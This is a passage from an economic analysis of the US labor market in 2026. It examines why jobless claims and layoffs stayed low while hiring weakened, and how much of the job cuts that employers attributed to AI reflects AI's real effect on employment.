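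A job opening also does not always lead to a hire. The Bureau counts a job as open if the position exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. It does not ask employers how hard they are trying to fill it. Openings across the economy rose to 7.7 million in October, the most since May 2024, while hires fell by about 100,000. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics said employers might want fewer workers or might be unable to find qualified ones, but "no one knows which".

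### Counts of WARN notices

WARN notices are the only official record of layoffs that haven't happened yet. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before they close a site with 50 or more workers, or lay off 50 or more people who make up at least a third of a site's staff. Some states have stricter rules. The notices go to state governments, which publish them in different formats and with different delays. A national count exists only because researchers gather and clean the state lists. Krolikowski and Lunsford did this and showed that the notices help predict unemployment.

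The legal threshold leaves out small layoffs, which seem to be getting more common. Fortune reported that an analysis by the jobs website Glassdoor found layoffs of fewer than 50 people had grown from well under half of all cuts in the mid-2010s to more than half by 2025, at least in some data. Glassdoor calls these "forever layoffs" because employers keep letting a few people go at a time.

The law adds together some rounds of layoffs at the same site within 90 days, so a company can't always avoid giving notice by splitting them up. But a company that spreads its cuts over a year or many offices may still never reach the threshold. The Challenger count would tend to miss such cuts too, because they would attract little press attention. JOLTS and the claims data would include many of them, and neither shows a rise. Small layoffs may therefore be replacing large ones without adding much to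 the total.

### The two reports of 3 December

On Thursday 3 December 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that announced job cuts had risen by 71% from October to November. The same day, the Labor Department reported 181,000 unemployment claims, the lowest number in 57 years. The first report seemed to show a surge in layoffs, but the second showed that employers were keeping almost all their workers.

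Most of the apparent conflict between announced job cuts and unemployment claims is a matter of scale. The 71% rise in announced cuts amounts to 31,327 positions. If every one had been a real job in the United States, and all the workers had lost their jobs in November and filed for benefits at an even pace through the month, claims would have risen by about 7,300 a week, or 4%. Claims moved by 22,000 in one week of July with no obvious cause, so even under these very generous assumptions, the rise in announcements would be hard to see in the claims data.

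The real effect in November was probably close to zero, because the announced cuts and the claims describe different periods. Under Goldman Sachs' two-month rule, late November's claims should be compared with the cuts employers announced in September. Those totaled only 43,281, which is consistent with the low claims in November. A large part of November's announced cuts may also come from Procter & Gamble's plan, which runs to 2030.

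The difference also arises because the two measures cover different job losses. Announced cuts to jobs abroad or unfilled posts never lead to a US unemployment claim, while many claims come from people whose employers announced nothing. If large companies cut back while small ones hold steady, announced cuts can rise steeply while claims barely change.

Severance pay widens the gap further. Workers at large companies are more likely to receive it, and some states make people wait for unemployment benefits until it runs out. A software engineer laid off with four months' pay may file four months later, or may have a new job by then and never file. Severance therefore delays or prevents claims from the kind of worker people have in mind when they worry about AI.

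The same arithmetic limits what claims can show about AI. Employers gave AI as the main reason for 10,970 of the cuts they announced in July. If all those workers had filed for benefits that month, they would have added about 2,500 claims a week to an average of 207,500, or a little over 1%. Claims would therefore look much the same whether or not AI had cost those people their jobs. Still, Axios took July's low claims as a sign that the country was far from the widespread layoffs some people expect from AI, and that seems right.

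### The November jobs report

A day later, on 4 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that payroll employment fell by 6,000 in November and the unemployment rate slipped from 4.1% to 4.0%. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributed the decline to job cuts. The payroll survey measures only the net change in employment, so it can't show whether job cuts caused the decline. Weak hiring is the likelier explanation because claims were so low.

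In the payroll survey, employers report how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The survey counts jobs, so someone with two jobs appears twice. It leaves out the self-employed, so it would not include a freelance illustrator or translator who loses clients to AI.

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that private employers added 6,000 jobs and government lost 12,000. Leisure businesses, including hotels and restaurants, lost 31,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. Health care added 17,000, fewer than in previous months. Manufacturers added 13,000, which Rainey attributes partly to the huge investment in AI. If so, AI investment created some factory jobs in a month when total employment did not grow.

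The Bureau also took 78,000 jobs off its estimates for September and October. It first put September's gain at 29,000, later raised it to 60,000, and then cut it to 3,000 in December, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). All three September estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and so is November's loss of 6,000.

October's gain was revised to 144,000, and employers added an average of about 47,000 jobs a month from September through November. The monthly average for the year had been 86,000 through October, but the revisions and the November loss lowered it to roughly 70,000. Before those revisions, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* showed twelve-month growth of a little more than half a percent. Employment was growing slowly in late 2026, and the November loss barely changes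 that conclusion.

The unemployment rate fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. If those 178,000 had kept looking for work, the rate would have been about 4.1%, the same as in October. Economists disagreed about whether this was bad news. Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong" and dismissed the fall in payrolls, arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. Rainey wrote that unemployment had fallen for what economists call the wrong reason.

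Weinberg's view fits the estimates, which economists repeated in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), that the economy now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The pay data fit his view less well, because wages should be rising quickly if employers are competing hard for scarce workers. Hourly pay grew by 3.0% over the year, less than the 3.7% rise in prices.

### People looking for a first job

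Graduates who can't find a first job have not been laid off, so they don't appear in claims, JOLTS layoffs or WARN notices. The household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, is the only one of these sources that can include them. It counts them as unemployed if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. Those who stop looking, whether they give up or go back to college, are no longer counted as unemployed.

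The survey also asks unemployed people how long they have been looking for work, and the Bureau classes those who reach 27 weeks as long-term unemployed. When employers rarely fire or hire, this group could grow even as new claims stay at record lows. Continuing claims would miss most of the increase because benefits usually run out before 27 weeks. Long-term unemployment and the jobless rates of young people and recent graduates are therefore better measures of harm from weak hiring than the headline rate. They are also noisier. Few surveyed households include a recent graduate looking for work, so a one-month jump may mean little.

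Job advertisements give an earlier but less direct view of hiring. Axios reported data from the job site Indeed showing that postings for entry-level jobs had been trending down since 2022 and in May 2026 were 7.5% lower than a year before. Postings for senior jobs had risen by nearly 15% over the same period. One would expect this pattern if AI were taking over the simpler tasks that companies used to give beginners, but also if cautious employers were making few hires and wanted each of them to be experienced. A count of advertisements can't distinguish between these explanations. In a November survey of service companies, which Brown quotes, one respondent said, "Business is growing, but we're utilizing AI to cover the workload."

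## Why layoffs can stay low while hiring is weak

Unemployment depends on how often people lose jobs and how quickly unemployed people find new ones. Layoff counts measure only job losses. Economists model both as flows into and out of unemployment, which shows how jobless claims can be at record lows while jobseekers struggle.

### The flow model

Let s be the share of employed people who lose their jobs and become unemployed in a month, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. With E people employed and U unemployed, s × E people enter unemployment each month and f × U leave it. Unemployment is steady when these flows are equal. Setting them equal and solving for the unemployed share of the labor force gives:

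steady unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

If s is 1% and f is 24%, the rate is 1/25, or 4%. If s falls to 0.9% and f to 21.6%, the rate is 0.9/22.5, which is also 4%. Fewer people lose their jobs in the second case, but they take longer to find another. The average spell out of work, 1/f, rises from 4.2 months to 4.6. The share of the unemployed who have been looking for more than six months, (1 − f)⁶, rises from 19% to 23%.

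The real share is higher. Hartman (2026), in *A frozen job market means nobody's getting laid off*, put it at 27.1% in early October, up from about a quarter in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers*. People who have been looking longer are less likely to find a job, whereas the simple model gives everyone the same chance. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment*, found that this gap has widened. Job finding has held up fairly well for people out of work for less than five weeks and has fallen most for those out for 27 weeks or more. The two Richmond Fed economists say the gap had previously widened only in recessions.

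The share of unemployed people who found work each month fell from 30% in January 2023 to 25% in January 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026). If s stayed at 1%, that drop alone would raise the steady unemployment rate from 3.2% to 3.8%, even with no increase in layoffs.

The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) applies the same formula to its own estimates of the two rates. Its definitions are broader, because f includes people who stop looking for work. For February 2026, Trading Economics' *United States Chicago Fed Hiring Rate for Unemployed Workers* lists s at 2.07% and f at 45.42%. These give an unemployment rate of 4.36%, close to the official rate. The calculated rate rose by about a percentage point from January 2023 to February 2026. Lower job finding accounts for almost 80% of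 the rise and job losses for the rest.

The Chicago Fed also found evidence that job losses may be higher than they look. Its estimate is low mainly because of government data, especially unemployment claims. Private sources, such as surveys and Google searches about unemployment, have pointed to a gradual rise in job losses since the second half of 2024. The rise is small, and some of the private series are too short to judge how well they predict, but it suggests that employers are slightly more willing to dismiss people than claims indicate.

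### How a firm can shrink without layoffs

A company with 10,000 employees can shrink by about a tenth in five months without laying anyone off. If 2% of its employees quit each month and it replaces none of them, it will have 9,039 left after five months. The reduction adds nothing to JOLTS layoffs or unemployment claims, and the Challenger report would include it only if the company announced it.

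The 2% is realistic, since Irwin gives the national quits rate for October 2026 as 2.1%. At 2% a month, a company that replaced half the people who quit would shrink by a tenth in ten and a half months, and one that replaced nobody would shrink by half in almost three years.

AI could reduce employment even while job cuts are falling, if companies use it to cover the work of people who leave. Suppose companies employing 5% of the country's roughly 160 million payroll workers stopped replacing people who quit. They would make about 160,000 fewer hires a month, more than twice the average monthly job growth of 2026. Total hires would fall by only about 3%, and layoffs would not change.

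In the opinion column *Why aren't employers hiring right now?* (2026), Peter St. Onge and E.J. Antoni argue that AI is encouraging companies to delay new hires rather than dismiss anyone. Berger (2026), in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*, also writes that employers are limiting headcount by hiring less rather than laying off more workers, but he does not attribute this to AI.

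Attrition has limits as a way to cut staff. Most people quit because they have somewhere better to go, so if many companies stop hiring, fewer people quit. Vicki Salemi of the jobs site Monster told Hartman that nervous workers stay put, which leaves their employers with no vacancies to fill and other jobseekers with nothing to apply for. The people who quit also may not be the ones whose work AI can do. A company that wants far fewer customer service staff may lose engineers instead. If AI greatly reduced the need for workers, attrition would eventually be too slow, and companies would turn to layoffs.

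### Memories of the post-pandemic shortage

Labor hoarding means keeping more workers than current sales require, usually because the employer expects to need them again. Employers struggled to fill jobs in 2021 and 2022, and many may not want to risk that again. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Economy enters ‘low-fire, low-hire’ stage* quotes one version of this reasoning: "We can't afford to let them go."

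In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that labor hoarding tends to appear when hiring slows after an exceptionally tight labor market. Since April 2023, job openings and hiring have fallen while layoffs have stayed historically low, which fits their argument. The burden on newcomers also fits, since they depend on new vacancies, unlike people with jobs.

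But hoarding should leave companies with idle workers and so reduce output per worker, which seems to be rising instead. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, a figure the government raised to 4.3% in late November, while employment barely grew. Rodgers and Kassens also write that businesses are putting efficiency ahead of expansion, which is hard to reconcile with paying people they don't need. Some industries may still be hoarding workers, but the practice can't be typical of the whole economy.

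Rehiring has also become easier. Art Papas, who runs the recruitment software company Bullhorn, said in CBS News' *Corporate profits are soaring even as layoffs mount*, published in late 2025, that companies felt freer to cut staff because they could find replacements more easily than during the pandemic. Irwin's chart shows job openings falling from 7.5% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, in March 2022 to 4.0% in December 2025. If fear of worker shortages were the main reason companies avoided layoffs, layoffs should have risen as that fear faded.

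The Cleveland Fed's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026), by Bruce Fallick, offers a rival explanation. Hires and quits usually fall together, but they are rarely both low when layoffs are low too. Fallick thinks this combination probably continues a decline in job turnover that goes back at least to the mid-1990s. Perhaps half of the decline comes from an older and better-educated population, and economists don't understand the rest well. Such a slow trend can explain why layoffs are lower than in earlier good years, but not why job finding dropped by a sixth in three years.

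### Fewer recent hires

Employers tend to dismiss their newest workers first, because new hires are more likely to turn out unsuited to the job and usually cost less to dismiss. When hiring slows, fewer employees are new, so layoffs can fall even if no employer has become more reluctant to dismiss workers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that employers lay off 3% of first-year workers each month and 0.5% of everyone else. If first-year workers are 20% of staff, the overall rate is 1%. If weak hiring reduces their share to 16%, the overall rate falls to 0.9%. Weak hiring alone causes this fall in s, which is the same as in the earlier example.

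Two findings offer some indirect support. Fallick lists a fall in the number of short-term jobs among the signs of lower turnover. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site, found that total departures, including quits and layoffs, had fallen even faster than hires. In April 2026, hires were 3.2% of employment and departures 3.1%, so jobs grew only because so few people left. Neither finding is proof, and JOLTS doesn't record how long dismissed workers had been in their jobs.

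The timing counts against a lack of recent hires as the main explanation for low layoffs. By Berger's account, hiring was "red-hot" in 2021 and into early 2022, so companies then had an unusually large number of new employees. If that number largely determined layoffs, they should have been high. But Ott (2026) reports in *Weekly U.S. jobless claims fall to 189,000* that weekly claims have stayed in much the same low range since the economy emerged from the pandemic recession. Labor hoarding could have kept layoffs low during the boom and a lack of new hires could have kept them low since, but that account needs two separate causes to explain why claims stayed low throughout.

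### A labor force that has stopped growing

Weak hiring has not raised unemployment in 2026, and the best-supported reason is that the labor force is growing slowly. In *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), Federal Reserve Board staff economists Murray and Vidangos attribute the slow growth to low immigration and an aging population, in which a smaller share of people work.

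The AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), written with economists at the Brookings Institution, estimates that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the US in 2026 than enter it. Births should exceed deaths by about 500,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time*), so the population would shrink by 115,000 at the midpoint of the migration estimates. The reversal is due far more to fewer arrivals than to deportations. Arrivals fell from around 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025 (Gooding, 2026, *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*).

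Nobody knows exactly how many new jobs the economy now needs to keep unemployment steady. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, collected these estimates of the monthly number:

| Estimate by | Jobs needed per month |
|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed | 77,000 |
| Brookings and AEI | 20,000 |
| Federal Reserve Board staff | 5,000 |
| Dallas Fed | Slightly below zero |

The 2026 data favor the lower estimates of how many new jobs the economy needs each month to keep unemployment steady. The unemployment rate fell from about 4.5% at the end of 2025 to 4.0% in November, and the number of unemployed people fell by roughly 850,000, while payrolls grew by only about 70,000 a month. If the economy had needed 77,000 new jobs a month, unemployment would have risen slightly. The fall implies that it needed close to zero, though this calculation is rough and mixes two surveys.

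Weak hiring could itself make the economy appear to need fewer jobs, if people leave the labor force because they can't find work. Two findings suggest that this is not the main explanation. Employ America's *Estimating Implied Breakeven Nonfarm Payroll Growth Using the Household Survey* notes that 80.7% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs in March 2026, the same as the 2024 average. Borovičková and Macaluso found that the rate at which unemployed people stop looking has fallen since 2023. Neither finding rules out discouragement among people under 25, who may never have started looking.

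With the number needed so low, it becomes normal for employment to fall in some months. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) reports Murray and Vidangos' calculation that employment is almost as likely to fall as to rise in a given month, even when the economy is growing at its full potential. They would not be surprised by a monthly loss of 100,000 jobs. The losses first reported for July and November 2026 were much smaller, so AI or another special cause isn't needed to explain them.

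There is some evidence that a shortage of workers also helps keep layoffs low. *Population Growth and Labor Market Fragility* (de Soyres, Fleck and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 118 recessions across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Unemployment rose less in recessions that followed slower population growth. For each percentage point of slower growth, it rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points less, depending on which other factors were included. Employers short of workers may well keep the ones they have in a downturn, although the comparison does not establish cause. In most of those countries, population growth slowed gradually through aging, whereas US immigration fell within two years.

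Slower labor-force growth can explain low unemployment alongside weak job growth, but it can't explain the fall in the job-finding rate, f. If employers were short of workers, the unemployed would find jobs faster, but they are finding them more slowly. Something must also have reduced employers' demand for new workers. The departure of immigrants may have caused part of that reduction, because immigrants also spend money and start businesses.

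### Tariffs and war

Hiring and firing are both expensive to reverse. An employer who doesn't know what tariffs or fuel will cost next year has good reason to postpone both, which would lower s and f together. Economists made this argument in a November 2025 Reuters report, saying that the administration's trade and immigration policies had made businesses reluctant to hire or lay off. Kyle Moore, chief economist at The Century Foundation, a think tank, made a similar argument to Hartman a year later, calling the result a "stagnation situation".

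Job growth slowed sharply when the tariffs arrived. Ott attributes the slowdown to the tariffs' erratic introduction, federal job cuts and the lingering effect of high interest rates.

But hiring had been falling for years by then. Berger dates the decline from early 2022, and the job-finding rate peaked around January 2023. The tariffs came in 2025 and the war with Iran in 2026, so they did not start the slump in hiring, though they may have prolonged it.

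Uncertainty also does little to prevent layoffs once companies face higher costs. Announced cuts have risen steeply at transportation companies, for example, which face both high fuel prices and disrupted trade. In April, Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics warned clients that expensive energy would eventually force companies to lay off "marginal workers". Seven months later, jobless claims were even lower, so either companies have been able to bear the costs or something has been offsetting them.

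### Demand from AI investment

Jay Hatfield, who heads the investment firm Infrastructure Capital Advisors, told Hartman that high interest rates and falling investment in housing would normally cause a recession, but that spending on AI and data centers has created enough jobs in technology and construction to offset their effects. In Marketplace's *Economists are looking for signs of changes* (2026), Ron Hetrick of the labor-data company Lightcast pointed to manufacturing, where employment has risen this year, as the clearest place to watch for this effect.

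If Hatfield is right, AI is one reason layoffs are low. The people who keep or gain jobs this way are mostly electricians, builders and factory workers, while the people most exposed to AI work in offices. AI could be raising demand for tradespeople and factory workers while reducing hiring of office workers, and the national layoff count would reflect only the increased demand.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Factories may also be hiring because of defense orders, since aerospace and defense companies led announced hiring plans in the summer. Total job growth has been so slow that any boost from AI investment must be modest or offset by losses elsewhere. Kathryn Anne Edwards, an independent labor economist, told Marketplace that monthly changes were "tiny jumps around a mean that is basically zero". AI investment may even discourage hiring at the companies paying for it. Ott writes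 that the spending is making companies reluctant to take people on.

If AI investment is supporting employment, a sharp drop in that investment should be followed by layoffs in construction and manufacturing.

### Telling AI attrition from an ordinary slowdown

Low layoffs and weak hiring are consistent with AI-driven attrition, but also with companies simply being cautious. The two should differ in other ways:

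| What to observe | If AI is driving attrition | If it is an ordinary slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Which leavers employers don't replace | Mostly those in jobs exposed to AI | Leavers in all kinds of jobs, especially where sales are weak |
| Output of the companies that hire less | Holds up or grows | Stalls or falls |
| When hiring falls | After a company adopts AI | After interest rates or costs rise, or sales fall |
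| When demand recovers | Hiring in exposed jobs stays low | Hiring recovers in all kinds of jobs |

The San Francisco Fed found that the job-finding rate of unemployed college graduates fell by 30% between January 2023 and January 2026. The rate fell by 18% for people with some college education and rose for those who had not finished high school. From 2006 to 2009, it fell at every level of education. Graduates usually find jobs quickly even when the economy is weak, so the recent decline does not look like a normal slump. AI is one possible reason, but the San Francisco Fed also lists a slowdown in technology companies and cuts in government contracting, which would hurt many of the same people.

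Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, tested the role of AI more directly by measuring how fast people left unemployment. They grouped workers by how firmly attached they were to the labor force and by whether their occupation's AI exposure was above or below the median. Among firmly attached workers, the more and less exposed groups had left unemployment at similar rates for decades, except briefly in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading. Since 2023, the more exposed group has left unemployment more slowly than the less exposed group.

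But they are a small share of the unemployed. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the total decline since July 2023, and workers in highly exposed ones account for at most a third. Even that third overstates AI's direct effect, because any general slowdown would also have hurt exposed workers. Most of the decline therefore seems to have causes other than AI.

The test could miss part of AI's effect in other ways. When a company doesn't replace someone who leaves, it doesn't hire a worker away from another company, so that company has no vacancy to fill. The person who ends up without a job may therefore be in an occupation whose work AI can't do. People looking for a first job have no previous occupation to score. The exposure scores come from a 2020 paper, written before ChatGPT, and may not reflect which jobs today's models can do.

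Hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and the gap between workers more and less exposed to AI opened only afterwards. This timing suggests that an ordinary slowdown, not AI, started the slump, though AI may have deepened it or kept hiring from recovering.

National output can't settle whether companies are doing more with the staff they have. St. Onge and Antoni argue that fast growth with so little hiring shows they are, but building data centers adds a great deal to output for each worker involved, so the economy could grow quickly without any other company becoming more productive. The useful comparison is between heavy users of AI and other companies whose sales are growing just as fast.

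Job openings in finance and professional services rose in October. This is an early test of what happens when demand recovers, and so far it counts against AI attrition. Employers using AI to avoid replacing workers who leave would not be expected to advertise more jobs in the fields most exposed to it. But JOLTS sorts openings by industry, not occupation, so a bank's new vacancies could be for the analysts it had stopped hiring or for engineers to build systems that replace those analysts.

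## AI as the stated reason for job cuts

An ordinary slowdown and AI can affect hiring figures in similar ways, so it makes sense to ask employers why they are cutting jobs. By the end of November 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas had attributed 214,218 announced cuts to AI since 2023, two thirds of them in 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

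### The record since 2023

In the first two years, 2023 and 2024, employers cited AI for roughly 17,000 job cuts, about 1% of all the cuts they announced. They cited it for a similar number in the first nine months of 2025, and then for 31,039 in October 2025 alone, Fortune (2025) reported. In the rows below that cover several months, each figure is the difference between two of the firm's running totals.

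| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 17,375 | 946,426 | 2% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| January to April 2026 | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August and September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
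| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Employers cited AI for 15,341 job cuts in March 2026, the first of five straight months in which it was the leading reason, according to the news feed on Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025). They attributed 112,713 cuts to AI from January to July, or 24% of all announced cuts, but only 8,688, or 6%, from August to October. Market and economic conditions had become the leading reason by September and remained so through November, even though AI-attributed cuts rose that month to more than 16 times October's number.

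AI systems did not get worse between May and October, so something else must explain the 97% fall in AI-attributed cuts. Most of it is probably due to the uneven timing of large announcements in the technology industry. Technology companies announced about 21,300 cuts a month from January to July and about 7,500 a month from August to October, a drop of 65%. AI-attributed cuts fell by 82% over the same periods, so employers were also citing AI for a smaller share of the cuts they announced.

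The mix of employers citing AI changed in November to include "consumer product makers and insurers, not just technology companies", according to Andy Challenger. Technology companies and insurers together announced 12,660 cuts that month, so at least 8,332 of the AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for its product-supply plan. If Challenger's firm attributed that whole plan to AI, the 10,400 to 15,600 jobs estimated earlier would make up about half to three quarters of November's AI-attributed cuts, and the rest would be fewer than July's 10,970. The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its cuts, but the apparent spread of AI-related cuts to new industries depends heavily on Procter & Gamble's four-year target.

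All these numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. Even if all 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January to November became actual US layoffs, they would equal less than 1% of US layoffs in that period.

### How the firm classes a cut

Each announced cut is counted under only one reason, so the AI figure can change depending on how a few large announcements with mixed motives, like Procter & Gamble's, are classified.

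In its July report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas described two cases to show how ambiguous the AI category can be. In one, the payments company Visa announced a 7% staff cut and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Challenger considered this case straightforward and counted the cuts as AI.

The other case was Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. After adopting software from Datavant, it eliminated 12 posts for utilization review nurses, who check whether a patient's treatment meets the criteria for insurance coverage. The New York State Nurses Association filed a grievance and said in a press release that the hospital was replacing people with AI. Hospital leaders called that description "misleading". Datavant advertises AI tools on its website, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so the firm tracking the job cuts recorded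 the 12 posts as "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses this label when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

The firm classifies job cuts by the employer's stated reason because it can't inspect the software. Its AI total includes Visa's cuts because Visa said that AI would reshape its work, which could be true even if no system was doing that work yet. The total leaves out the cuts at Montefiore, where, according to the union, software had taken over the tasks of 12 identifiable nurses.

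AI-attributed cuts also appear to have grown more slowly when cuts labeled "possibly AI" are included. The firm gave that label to 20,219 cuts in 2025, but only to Montefiore's 12 in the first seven months of 2026. Companies had apparently begun to name AI instead of hinting at it, a change Andy Challenger described as a swing "from hedging to aggressively citing it". AI-attributed cuts from January to November rose by 160% over the year, or by about 90% if the "possibly AI" cuts are added to both years. That is still a large increase, but a good part of the headline growth may come from employers describing the same kind of cut more bluntly.

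### Why employers might cite AI too often

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. A company that attributes layoffs to weak sales or to hiring too many people in 2021 and 2022 is admitting to a problem or a mistake, whereas citing AI makes the same cuts look like foresight. Andy Challenger said that naming AI in an announcement "can win over investors" but also put off current and future employees.

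Technology companies have an extra motive to cite AI, because many of them sell it and saying that it has replaced some of their own staff advertises the product. 中财网's Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) names Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that had announced large AI-related cuts earlier in the year. Before November, Andy Challenger described such cuts as "limited outside of the Tech sector". Health care companies announced 34,426 cuts from January to July, but his firm had only ever attributed one round in that sector to AI, which was 39 jobs at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

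This concentration is weak evidence of whether AI caused the cuts, because layoffs that AI did cause would also appear first at software companies. Those companies adopt AI early and employ many programmers and support staff, whose work current AI does comparatively well.

AI can also be the real reason for a job cut even when it hasn't taken over the work. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas's June report, Andy Challenger said that technology companies were automating roles but also "reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". A company that dismisses 500 people to help pay for data centers can truthfully cite AI as the reason, even if no software does their former work. This isn't AI washing, but it means that the count of cuts attributed to AI shouldn't be read as the number of jobs AI can now do.

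AI washing doesn't explain the swings in the monthly figures well. Investors presumably still liked efficiency in October, when employers cited AI for just 1,265 cuts. A constant motive could raise the count every month, but it can't explain why the count fell so far in the autumn and then rose again.

### Why employers might leave AI out

Under the nurses' union's new contract, Montefiore would have to meet union leaders if it replaced staff with AI. The hospital therefore had a reason to deny that it was doing so, and the union had a reason to say that it was.

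Employers without unions face a milder version of the same problem. The staff who remain after an AI layoff may wonder who will be next, and the good ones can leave. New regulations are meant to produce better information, but Andy Challenger expects them to make companies "even more careful in their announcements", which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to follow from existing public information.

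Some AI-related cuts may also be recorded under other reasons. From January to July, employers attributed 57,476 cuts to restructuring and 34,702 to cost-cutting, and either term could cover a reorganization around AI. If a quarter of those cuts were really due to AI, the AI total for the period would be about a fifth higher. The quarter is hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies could easily check the true share.

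Attrition is probably a much bigger omission, because it usually involves no announcement. The arguments that employers cite AI too often and too rarely are therefore partly about different things. Employers may exaggerate AI's role in the layoffs they announce while saying nothing about the jobs they leave unfilled. Surveys can pick up some of these unfilled jobs because they ask about hiring as well as dismissals.

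### What executives report in surveys

Several central banks have surveyed companies about AI and jobs. The banks publish totals without naming companies, so respondents have little reason to exaggerate AI's effect to impress investors or understate it to avoid alarming staff.

The newest is the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), based on a survey in August of companies in New York and northern New Jersey. It found that 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers had used AI in the previous six months, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier. The New York Fed then asked the users how they had adjusted their workforces:

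| Response to AI among service firms that use it | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers than they otherwise would have | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | About the same as in 2026 | 13% |

No manufacturer reported laying off workers because of AI in either year, though a few said in 2026 that they had hired fewer people. Retraining was much more common. Just over a third of the service firms that use AI had retrained staff because of it.

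For every service firm that laid off workers because of AI, nearly four hired fewer people because of it. This is some of the most direct evidence that layoff counts capture only the smaller part of employers' response to AI. These percentages neither show nor rule out a net loss of jobs. Almost as many firms hired more people because of AI as hired fewer, but each firm counts once, whatever its size, so one large bank that froze recruitment could outweigh a dozen small agencies that each took on a specialist.

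The rise from 1% to 4% is in the same direction as the Challenger figures, but it may reflect only a handful of companies. AI use within these firms was also still limited. At the median service firm with AI, 17% of workers used it.

Other surveys cover more of the economy but are older. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of US finance chiefs run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The researchers collected 603 responses from the survey's regular panel in November and December 2025 and another 145 from other senior finance executives by mid-January. The executives said AI had a negligible effect on how many people they employed in 2025. The average effect they expected for 2026 was also close to zero, but large companies expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.8%.

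Fortune (2026) reported that about 44% of the finance chiefs in the same study planned at least some AI-related cuts. The researchers calculated that these cuts would remove about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4% of roughly 125 million. About half would be white-collar. John Graham, a co-author who directs the survey, said it was "not the doomsday job scenario" of some headlines.

The 502,000 isn't comparable with the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, though Fortune called it a ninefold increase. The 55,000 are cuts that employers announced and blamed on AI. The 502,000 is an estimate for all companies, most of which never announce a layoff, and a company can reach its target partly by leaving posts empty. If the finance chiefs' plans for 2026 were right and every cut attributed to AI through November was genuine, more than 70% of the reduction took place without an announcement that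 blamed AI, and so is missing from the Challenger count.

The largest of these surveys, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee. But they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

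### Whether the surveys contradict the Challenger count

Nine in ten executives say that AI has had no effect on employment, yet AI is the leading stated reason for job cuts. Employers may have been blaming AI for cuts it didn't cause, but these surveys don't establish that.

Both findings can easily be true. The 55,000 cuts attributed to AI in 2025 come to 0.04% of 125 million jobs. An effect that small wouldn't be visible in any survey average, and the finance chiefs would be right to call it negligible. Announcements also come mostly from large companies, which are the ones that expect AI to shrink their workforces. Both sets of figures would result if the typical firm had no AI layoffs and a few very large firms had thousands.

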